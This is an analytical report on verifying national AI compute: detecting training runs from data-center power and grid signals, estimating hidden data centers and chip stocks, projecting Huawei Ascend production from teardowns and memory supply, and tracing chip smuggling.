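Large training runs make a whole site's power draw rise and fall in a way that ordinary use of a model does not. The chips draw more power while calculating than while exchanging corrections to the model's parameters. They all wait for one another before starting the next batch of data, so thousands of small changes in power happen at once.

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model this as a cycle that repeats about once a second. Calculation takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power draw falls by about 30% on average during the exchange. The rate depends on the model and the hardware. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of real training jobs whose power swings repeat at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds.

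A system that answers users' requests has no such shared cycle. Requests join and leave at every step, so its power draw varies irregularly.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a power meter could detect the rhythm of a large training run. They used simulated data, combining Ko and Zhu's model of training with their own model of inference. A large training run took 90% of the AI load in one set of five-minute traces, and inference replaced it in the other. Both sets also included eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, so the detector had to find the large run among weaker rhythms.

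The detector splits each trace into 16-second frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each one, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly between frames. It allows for slow changes because real training speeds up and slows down, for example when one overheated chip delays all the others. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a stable rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm drifted by about 0.1 Hz. The new detector found at least 96% of undisguised runs at every level of drift tested, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

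A fairly basic meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages the power over no more than half a second for each. With a one-second average, the high and low parts of a typical cycle cancelled out, and detection fell to 32%. An operator can disguise training, but this requires extra compute.

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute trace, a site with no large training run would trigger about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 traces. An observer therefore has to combine many traces. Kimpson and colleagues did this with a stricter test, which raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

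These figures may not carry over to a real data center, where equipment and workloads could differ from the simulation. Measurements on real hardware do support the basic idea. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment that separated training from other work with 97% accuracy, but its probe was clamped around an individual chip's power cables. They also acknowledge that their method detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, and some large batches of inference can have a similar cycle. They found that power management on a single Nvidia A100 produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz when the load varied.

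### Measuring the rhythm from elsewhere on the grid

The method requires a meter on the site's own power supply, outside the operator's control. Inspectors could install one under an agreement, but a state without access to the site would have to use measurements taken elsewhere on the grid.

Electricity companies already have instruments fast enough to record swings in a data center's power use. Synchrophasors, which take precisely timed measurements across a grid, commonly report 30 or 60 times a second. Cheerla describes a year-long record from Dominion, the main electricity company in Northern Virginia's data center region, that contained power swings at about 0.40 Hz. The swings came from the regular cycling of a data center's workload, though engineers first took them for a fault in the grid's stability.

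Dominion also recorded a 14.7 to 14.8 Hz oscillation that lasted about two hours and came from an area with many data centers. The owner of one facility confirmed that the input stage of its backup power units was the cause. An outsider with the same recording but no contact with the owner could have mistaken this electrical fault for a sign of computing activity.

Operators can also compare several sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes an index calculated from the power readings that substations routinely send to grid operators. The index measures how much of the variation in power across a group of substations follows one common pattern. If ten substations vary independently and by similar amounts, the expected share is about a tenth. A much higher share suggests that their loads are coordinated, possibly because one training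 run is spread over several campuses. An outside observer would again need the operator's data to calculate the index.

Power oscillations can travel far across a grid. In 2019, a 200 MW oscillation that began in Florida was still about 50 MW when it reached New England, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*. Oscillations also affect the grid's frequency, which anyone can measure at a wall socket on the same grid. A state could therefore collect some information without entering the data center or hacking the electricity company.

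Ko and Zhu simulated what such measurements might show. They added seven 1 GW data centers to a model of the grid in western North America and let a fifth of each site's load fluctuate. Grid frequency at generators then swung by up to about 0.2 Hz from peak to trough, and its strongest rhythm matched that of the data centers' demand. In a model of the northeastern grid with three such sites, the largest swing was about 0.1 Hz.

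These results probably exaggerate what an outsider could see. Both simulated grids had unstable oscillations of their own, which amplified the effect, and a real grid could not operate for long in that condition. The size of the swings also depended on where the data centers were and how the grid responded at each frequency, so an outsider who measured a 0.1 Hz swing would need a good model of the grid to calculate how many megawatts caused it.

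An event in Virginia on July 22, 2026 gives a rough idea of how much data centers can move a grid's frequency. After a fault, about 3,800 MW of data center load there switched to backup power, and the grid's frequency reached 60.092 Hz. If it started at the normal 60 Hz, each 1,000 MW raised it by about 0.024 Hz. A training run using all of Horinger's 170 MW might swing by about 50 MW, which by the same ratio would move the frequency of a similar grid by about a thousandth of a hertz. A swing that repeats every second could have an even smaller effect because the grid has little time to respond, unless the grid resonates at that frequency.

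The observer would then have to find this tiny signal among the effects of every other load and identify its source. Long recordings would help in finding the signal, but engineers' methods for tracing oscillations to a source rely on measurements from many points on the grid. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that research on oscillations from AI workloads is scarce. Cheerla's catalogue of 19 field observations contains no case in which a distant observer identified a training run.

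The signal is harder to read when a site runs several jobs at once. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) explains that the combined power swing of independent jobs grows only with the square root of their number. Nine equal jobs would produce about three times the swing of one, although they use nine times the power. Some electricity companies are also limiting the swings to protect the grid. Southern Company, in the southeastern United States, allows a site no more than 10 MW of variation in any narrow band of frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz.

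A state without access can realistically get a clear load pattern only by stealing it from the electricity company or placing a device close to the site's supply. Wasil and colleagues list grid data obtained through espionage and devices that measure grid activity as possible sources. Monthly billing records would show energy use but not the rhythm of training. To see that rhythm, a spy would need at least two readings a second from a point near the site, and the electricity company may not keep such recordings.

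## How large a hidden data center could be

Satellite images and electricity records help only when an analyst already has a site to examine. A government also has to allow for data centers missing from its list of known sites, and what it should conclude from an omission depends on the reason for it.

An undiscovered site is one nobody has looked for in the right place. An unattributed site has been mapped, but outsiders don't know who owns or uses it. A concealed site is one its owner has deliberately hidden or disguised. People often confuse these. For example, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes Epoch AI's map of American sites, many of which were hidden only in the sense that nobody had mapped them.

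A site whose user is unknown distorts a national estimate the least. If outsiders can't tell whether ByteDance uses VNET's campus at Ulanqab, they may misjudge how many chips ByteDance has access to, but they still count the campus's chips towards China's total.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence against a concealed site than against one that is merely undiscovered. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a province contains a large AI site missing from every list. If a search had a 90% chance of finding such a site and finds nothing, the analyst's estimate should fall to 9%. If the owner would have disguised the site so well that the search had only a 30% chance of finding it, the estimate should fall only to 41%.

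### How much open research has found

Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025 with 13 large American sites. They held about 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 15% of the 15 million that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%. The range around that figure is wide, from 30% to 79%, partly because the calculation divides the estimated capacity of the known sites by an estimated total from chip sales.

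Most of the missing half is probably undiscovered rather than concealed. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It finds sites through company announcements, news, other databases and social media, and sometimes by luck. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

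Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses obscure sites and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. With efficient chips, 100 MW of IT power can support the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s, which is more than Huawei's Horinger campus now runs. A site that size could stay off Epoch AI's list even if no one tried to hide it, although the list includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

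### What size stands out

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling equipment that AI sites of different sizes need with the equipment on ordinary buildings.

| Computing capacity | Power | Visible cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Very unusual on a building of about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment |
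| 100 H100e | About 0.1 MW | A few small outdoor units, with the computers in a 12-metre container | Much like ordinary air conditioning |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 m² have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore a strong clue to a hidden data center. An analyst studying China would need to know how common cooling towers are on ordinary buildings there.

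Electricity records also become less useful as data centers get smaller. A supplier can easily see a steady 10 MW load but may not be able to tell it from a cryptocurrency mine, and the US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States alone. A 0.1 MW load resembles that of any business that runs refrigerators day and night, and the United States has millions of mid-size commercial customers.

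Observers detect heat and power, and the number of H100e that a given amount of power supports depends on the chips. A 10 MW site would provide about 5,000 H100e at Horinger's efficiency and nearly 12,000 at the efficiency of SpaceX's Colossus 2. A hidden site using smuggled Nvidia chips could therefore have more than twice the computing capacity of an equally visible site using Huawei's.

The 10 MW limit rests mainly on one test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a program that judges whether an image shows a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

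Four misses are weak evidence, because a search that could find half of all such small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. None of the four was close to 10 MW, so the test doesn't show whether sites between 3.2 and 10 MW can be found. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open-source researchers.

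### Why a search produces so many false alarms

Even a very accurate detection program could produce mostly false alarms when searching a whole country. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has a million commercial and industrial buildings, of which 20 are concealed AI sites. A program that finds all 20 and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one in 500 flagged buildings would be a real AI site.

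A government could afford to buy a recent, sharp image of every candidate building. At several thousand dollars per image, checking 10,000 buildings would cost tens of millions of dollars. But sharper images would not settle every case, especially if the owners had disguised the real sites.

A second kind of evidence would help more. If a check of electricity records also wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, and missed none of the AI sites, about 100 false alarms would remain alongside the 20 real sites. This assumes the two checks' errors are unrelated. Koopmanschap and Barten treat visual and electrical evidence as independent, which seems too hopeful, because a chemical plant with a lot of cooling equipment is also likely to use a lot of electricity around the clock. In any case, a rival state's electricity companies would not hand over their records.

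If a leak from staff narrows the search to a district with 2,000 buildings, the same program raises only about 20 false alarms, and an analyst can examine each one in an afternoon or two. Epoch AI found Amazon's buildings in Mississippi this way, after a newspaper had narrowed the search to one county.

### What chip accounting can rule out

An analyst who can't find every data center can still estimate how many chips are available to fill the hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten begin with 20.2 million "chips" produced worldwide, a figure from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, but the unit is actually the H100 equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share at about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, which is consistent with a total of about 20 million H100e. The number of physical chips can be quite different, since it would take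 about 1.3 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to equal a million H100e.

Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it assigned about 1.1 million to Chinese companies as a group and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million H100e unaccounted for. They use that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

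That limit is less secure than it sounds, because Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, and a company on its list could keep them in a building that nobody has found. A government that wanted to hide a program could take chips from a well-known company without changing the unexplained remainder.

The remainder is also small compared with the possible errors. If the estimate of 20.2 million H100e were 5% too low, another million would exist uncounted. Some of the chips that seem to be missing may be on their way to a data center, because Epoch AI often counts chips as delivered when they reach a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more.

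The 1.1 million H100e assigned to China are the chips that concern an analyst in Washington, so it makes no sense to treat them as a leftover. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through 2025.

Chip accounting can still rule out very large hidden sites. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater and Meta's Hyperion to reach about 5 million H100e each when complete. On the figures above, China could not have had a secret site of that size, even if smuggling matched the highest estimate and every Chinese chip were in one place. Chip accounting can't rule out a site with 100,000 H100e, which would need less than a tenth of the chips attributed to China.

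### Could a state hide a large site?

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that hiding a frontier-scale site is very difficult. The cooling equipment is visible, and construction involves thousands of people from several organisations, any of whom might talk. About 3,000 workers were on site at Stargate Abilene in July 2025. Epoch AI therefore considers the popular comparison with the secret Manhattan Project somewhat misleading.

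Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident. They conclude that outsiders cannot rule out an actively concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they agree that hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They acknowledge that they did not investigate active concealment in depth and that what it could achieve is very uncertain.

Much of this disagreement is about the size of the site. Epoch AI has gigawatt sites in mind. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* puts the power needed for 100,000 H100s at about 150 MW, including servers and networking. A state could quite possibly hide the smaller site but not the larger one.

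A hidden site of 100,000 H100e would matter more in China than in the United States. It would add little to US national capacity, since it would have about 7% of the capacity that Epoch AI now lists for Colossus 2 alone. In China, it would exceed the operating capacity of Horinger, one of the country's largest known AI sites. It could also train a serious model, since according to Epoch AI, xAI used about 100,000 H100e to train Grok 4, a leading model in 2025.

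A state might also build underground or underwater. The same paper judges the underwater option comparatively unlikely, because large training runs need constant repairs by hand, but does not dismiss the risk. It considers underground sites and sites disguised as industry more plausible. Seismic sensors can help confirm that an underground site is active, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that somebody has to place them nearby, so the sensors are little use for finding the site.

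The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, recommends that the United States and China slow AI development together and open their data centers to each other's inspectors. One branch of the scenario assumes that a covert project keeps about 500,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at the start of 2029, or 0.25% of a world total of about 200 million. According to *AI 2040*, such a project would very likely be discovered, and it is even more likely that better monitoring technology and lie detectors would rule one out by 2040.

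*Additional research for Plan A* estimates how much AI computing capacity China could obtain through a competent effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the agreement. The team is 80% confident that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before any allowance for detection after the agreement began. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

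Applying the same percentages to the 20.2 million H100e in Koopmanschap and Barten's calculation gives about 20,000 to 280,000 H100e. This overlaps with the range they could not rule out, although the AI Futures Project starts from how many chips a state could divert, while Koopmanschap and Barten start mainly from how large a building outsiders would miss.

The Plan A estimate also assumes more cooperation than a government would have after a break in relations. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, explains that the two countries would find chips outside the giant data centers through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips. Together they would locate about 98.5% of existing chips. Without an agreement, neither country's analysts would have a right to see the customer records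 of the other's chip companies, such as Huawei and Nvidia.

A state that has made no agreement has less reason to hide its data centers. It might still want to protect a site from sabotage or avoid drawing attention to smuggled chips, but hiding the site would make construction slower and more expensive. Huawei built Horinger in the open, where commercial satellites could photograph every stage of the work.

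## Teardowns, yields and memory supply in domestic chip production

Customs records do not show how many AI chips China makes for itself. A chip made in Shanghai for a data center in Inner Mongolia never crosses a border, though some of its parts may have.

Publicly listed chip companies sometimes publish how many chips they make and sell. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, reported that it made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,000 small chips meant for other devices and estimated sales of about 110,000 AI chips, or roughly 29,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Huawei, whose Ascend chips lead the Chinese market, does not publish these figures, so outsiders have to estimate its output from factory capacity and the supply of parts.

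A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. An AI chip is a package that holds one or more dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data. The dies and the memory usually come from different companies. Anyone who obtains a single chip can find out who made its parts and by what process, but not how many such chips exist.

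### How a teardown works

*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of the Kirin 9030 in unusual detail. The Kirin 9030 is a Huawei phone processor, which is much easier to buy than an AI chip. It was made by SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs).

Analysts start by opening the package. In this phone the memory sits on top of the processor, so they had to remove it to reach the processor die. Markings on the memory identified its maker. Some phones had Samsung memory, but examples of the most expensive version had memory from either Samsung or CXMT, China's largest memory maker. An analyst who opened only one of those phones would have missed a supplier. X-ray scans also showed the size of the CXMT dies inside their package, which was consistent with the known density of one of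 the company's processes.

The analysts then photographed and measured the processor die. It covers about 140 mm², almost the same area as its predecessor, but has more processor cores and larger caches, which suggested a denser manufacturing process.

To identify the process, the analysts cut thin slices through the die and examined them with an electron microscope. They measured the distances between repeated features, such as 57 nanometres from one transistor gate to the next and 32.5 nanometres between the lowest metal wires. They used these measurements to calculate a density of about 113 million transistors per square millimetre.

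The analysts then compared the slices with a chip from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. TSMC's N6 process has a similar density, about 108 million transistors per square millimetre, but its lowest wires are roughly 40 nanometres apart and its gate contacts are in a different place. SMIC's closer wires probably require four-fold patterning, a laborious way to draw lines finer than SMIC's machines can print directly. Analysts can tell the two foundries' dies apart because foundries can reach the same density with different dimensions. They cannot tell from the slices what share of the dies on SMIC's wafers worked.

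### Who made the parts of the Ascend

TSMC made the original Ascend 910, and TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* identifies the process as N7+. Export controls ended Huawei's open access to TSMC in late 2020, so outsiders had reason to expect SMIC to make the next version, the 910B, on its own 7 nm-class process. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared photographs of the two dies, found fewer cores on the 910B, and described it as allegedly made by SMIC. But a photograph mainly shows a chip's layout, which Huawei can change without changing manufacturers.

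Reverse engineering later linked the 910B to TSMC. According to Epoch AI, the 910B's dies matched ones that TSMC had officially made for Sophgo, a Chinese firm. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities.

Teardowns of the 910C, which combines two dies in one package, gave a similar result. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had obtained one and completed its first analyses. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) then reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with components from Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big South Korean memory makers. The HBM was an older generation. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production had since stopped.

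The discovery of TSMC dies in Huawei's chips showed that rising sales did not necessarily mean rising capacity at SMIC. Many of the chips used dies from a fixed stock of TSMC parts. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected that stock to run out by about mid-2026.

Estimates of that stock vary. TrendForce cites a think-tank report that TSMC made over 2 million dies, enough for a million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose laboratory took the Kirin apart, estimates 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Those chips would use all 2.9 million dies, leaving none for packaging losses. If a fifth of the packages failed, the stock would make about 1.5 million chips rather than 1.85 million.

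The teardowns don't show what share of all 910Cs contain TSMC dies, because the samples analysts obtain are not random and several may come from one batch. If the samples were random and half of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies, five samples would all contain TSMC dies only about once in 32 tries. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire says SMIC may have made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies, while Patel and colleagues count dies from both foundries.

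### From wafers to finished chips

As the TSMC stock runs out, SMIC's own output matters more. The usual formula is:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

Yield is the share of dies that work, and packaging yield is the share of packages that still work after assembly. The simplest model of yield, the Poisson model, assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random:

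Y = exp(−A × D)

A is the die's area in square centimetres, and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Yield falls quickly as dies get larger because a single defect can ruin the whole die.

Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei's plans puts the area of each 910C die at about 6.65 cm². A standard 30-centimetre wafer holds about 80 complete dies of that size. The table shows how doubling the defect density affects output.

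| | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.2 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 51% | 26% |
| Working dies per wafer | about 41 | about 21 |
| 910Cs a year from 20,000 wafers a month, at 80% packaging yield | 3.9 million | 2.0 million |

Doubling the number of defects on a wafer can roughly halve the output of working chips, and outsiders have no way to measure that number. Satellite images can show that SMIC has built a new factory, but not how many defects its machines leave on a wafer.

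Patel and colleagues assign at most 20,000 wafers to Ascend dies in their baseline scenario. They write that this would produce "millions" of dies a month, but the wafers would hold only 1.6 million, including defective ones, so they probably mean millions a year.

Press reports of SMIC's yield are less informative than they seem. Epoch AI cites figures below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC, and notes that yield depends on the chip's design. If SMIC got 50% on a 137 mm² phone die, the same defect density would give a yield of only about 3% on a 910C die. If it got 50% on the 910C die itself, its defect density would be about 0.1 per cm², and it could supply Huawei with millions of chips a year.

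A teardown can establish the size of a die, which Huawei has since reduced. Epoch AI's study reports that the Ascend 950, the successor to the 910C, uses two dies of about 4 cm² each, probably to improve yield. About 143 of these dies fit on a wafer. At 0.2 defects per cm², about 64 would work, three times as many as with the larger die. Doubling the defect density from 0.1 to 0.2 would cut output of the smaller die by only a third, so estimates for the 950 depend less on the defect density, which is unknown.

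The Poisson model also treats every die as either perfect or useless. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, explain that Huawei sorts both dies and memory into grades and sells weaker combinations as separate versions of the 950. Huawei can therefore sell more chips than the model predicts, but some have less computing power than the best version.

The number of wafers is uncertain too. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. SMIC uses much of it for phone processors and could switch some to AI chips without any change outside the factory. Other factories may add to the total. Huawei is building its own, and according to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its two latest 7 nm-class processes to another Chinese foundry on government orders.

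### Why memory may be the tighter limit

Huawei's Ascend chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as working dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's and TSMC's dies could have supported far more Ascend chips in 2025 than the 805,000 they expected Huawei to make, and that HBM was the bottleneck. As further evidence, they cited China's trade negotiations with the United States, in which Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM but not for more access to TSMC or chipmaking machines.

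Few companies make HBM, and until recently almost all of China's supply was foreign. An analyst can therefore calculate the most chips China could make from its stockpile without knowing SMIC's yield. The United States announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance from December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks that month, and that China accumulated 13 million from all suppliers. A 910C needs eight stacks of 16 GB, so 13 million stacks are enough for at most 1.6 million 910Cs.

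Epoch AI turned this ceiling into a running balance to estimate how much remained at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that 80% of packages worked. It then subtracted the memory in about 300,000 910Bs, which need four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs:

stacks Huawei received = 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million

stacks already used = (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million

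chips still possible = (10.4 million − 7.6 million) × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000 910Cs

The result is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to the share of the stacks that Huawei received. Huawei could have made only 150,000 more 910Cs if it had received 70% of the stacks, but 410,000 more if it had received 90%.

Smuggled memory raises the ceiling by an uncertain amount. Two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly supplied HBM to China after the controls began. Epoch AI estimated the quantity by assuming that the distributors' unusually high revenue came from smuggled memory sold at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the estimate highly speculative but adds the resulting 150,000 chips to the 280,000, for a total of 430,000 910Cs in 2026. Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed by September 2025, since the distributors' revenue had returned to normal.

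### Conflicting estimates for 2025

Published estimates of China's or Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The lowest, 200,000 chips, came from the US Commerce Department in June 2025.

| Estimate for 2025 | Number of chips | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | May count only chips made entirely in China |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000 to 400,000 | A plan, not a count of finished chips |
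| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 700,000 | Assumes equal numbers of 910Bs and 910Cs |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Includes TSMC dies and foreign HBM; 653,000 are 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | about 800,000 | Relies mainly on SemiAnalysis for the 910C |

The lowest and highest figures probably differ mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have left out chips with foreign parts. Patel and colleagues reject the 200,000 figure because SMIC could exceed it by devoting only a small share of its capacity to Ascend dies. That objection is weak if the figure covers only chips with no foreign parts, because they also argue that China had very little HBM of its own.

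McGuire also attributes to SemiAnalysis a low figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, give 805,000 for that year. Their figure for the number of 910C chips that Chinese-made memory could support in 2026 is 250,000 to 300,000, so McGuire may have taken a forecast for the wrong year.

Bernstein's total is only 13% below SemiAnalysis's, but the gap in computing capacity is wider because their chip mixes differ and a 910C has more than twice the computing power of a 910B. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, Bernstein's mix comes to about 390,000 H100 equivalents and SemiAnalysis's to about 550,000.

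Epoch AI used the SemiAnalysis figure for the 910C because it was the most detailed, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025, from 450,000 to 620,000 H100 equivalents, therefore excludes some estimates that other analysts still defend. In July 2025 Epoch AI cited a report of 200,000 910Bs made in 2024, but it now estimates about 400,000.

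Epoch AI's running totals put Huawei's sales at 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by March 2026. Its yearly figures imply that Huawei had sold about 650,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, which would mean it sold more than 250,000 in the next three months. That would be over half of the 910Cs that Epoch AI's roadmap study expects for all of 2026.

These disagreements hardly affect a comparison with the United States. McGuire calculates that even 800,000 910Cs would have provided only about 5% of the computing power that Nvidia produced in 2025. The disagreements matter much more for estimating China's compute stock, where a fourfold difference could change how many large training runs the country can carry out at once.

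### The 2026 estimate and the Ascend 950

Epoch AI's roadmap study has a median estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026, which it builds up from the available memory.

| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Remaining stockpile of foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

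Together these chips come to about 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's estimated output for the year. The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's expectations, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the 750,000 figure for the 950PR also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

A year earlier, Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. The main difference is the 950PR, which Huawei designed for reading the user's prompt, a part of inference where memory speed matters less. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models, but the 950PR can use it, so Huawei's stockpile of HBM does not limit how many it can make.

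The number of 950DTs Huawei can make depends on how quickly CXMT can expand its HBM production. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT will go from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate only at the end of 2026, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

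CXMT's reported yield has changed within weeks. In October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the company would begin making HBM3E, a more advanced type, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked. SK Hynix's yield is about 70%. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) linked the decision to China's memory shortage. By December, *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026) reported an analysis that mass production had begun with a yield of 40%.

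If CXMT's true yield rose from 20% to 40%, it would get twice as much memory from the same wafers, but with a five-month delay, most of the benefit would come in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about a million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will remain around four years behind through 2030.

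No physical teardown of the Ascend 950 appears to be public, and the evidence about its memory is conflicting. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR does not use HBM, based on the chip's low memory speed and a purported photograph in which the memory sits far from the dies. Shan and Patel tested a working 950PR and describe its memory as 128 GiB of HBM. Huawei's monitoring software also labels it that way, though the label could be left over from earlier chips.

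Their tests timed how long each core took to read from a series of memory addresses. The cores fell into two groups, matching the chip's two dies, so an analyst can learn about a chip's layout without opening the package. Timing cannot identify the company that made the memory, however. If the 950PR does use HBM, half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would depend on an HBM supply that Epoch's model does not include.

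## Chip imports and smuggling

China has foreign chips, mainly Nvidia's, as well as those it makes at home. Some of the foreign chips arrived legally, and others arrived through diversion, the movement of export-controlled chips out of a legal supply chain to a forbidden destination. Dealers inside China then resell most of the diverted chips to the companies that use them. An analyst can estimate smuggling from either diversion or resale, but adding the two estimates would count the same chips twice.

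### The records that chips leave

A legal import appears in both countries' customs records and in the seller's revenue, but neither source gives a count of AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses customs code 854231 as a proxy for AI chips and 847180 for servers, although 854231 covers processors and controllers of every kind. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose 366% in a year, to $1.87 billion in March 2025, but Tom's Hardware cautioned that such codes do not distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.

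Nvidia reports revenue by where it bills customers, not where it ships the chips, according to TrendForce. In a quarter when Nvidia projected revenue of $43 billion, Malaysia imported $5.33 billion of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. Nvidia's accounts don't show whether those chips stayed in Malaysia.

Even an accurate dollar figure is hard to convert into computing capacity. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export controls, so it does little arithmetic for its price. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began requiring licences for them in April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as about 220,000 H100e, which is about 12,000 H100e per billion dollars. The banned servers in the largest smuggling case provide about 56,000 H100e per billion dollars. An analyst who knows only the value of a shipment could misjudge its computing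 capacity by a factor of nearly five.

Smugglers try to leave no record of diversion, so the evidence comes mostly from indictments, seizures and journalists. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers containing AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The $13 million shipment was listed as computer components in its paperwork, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). Seizures provide firm quantities and dates, but only for shipments that were intercepted.

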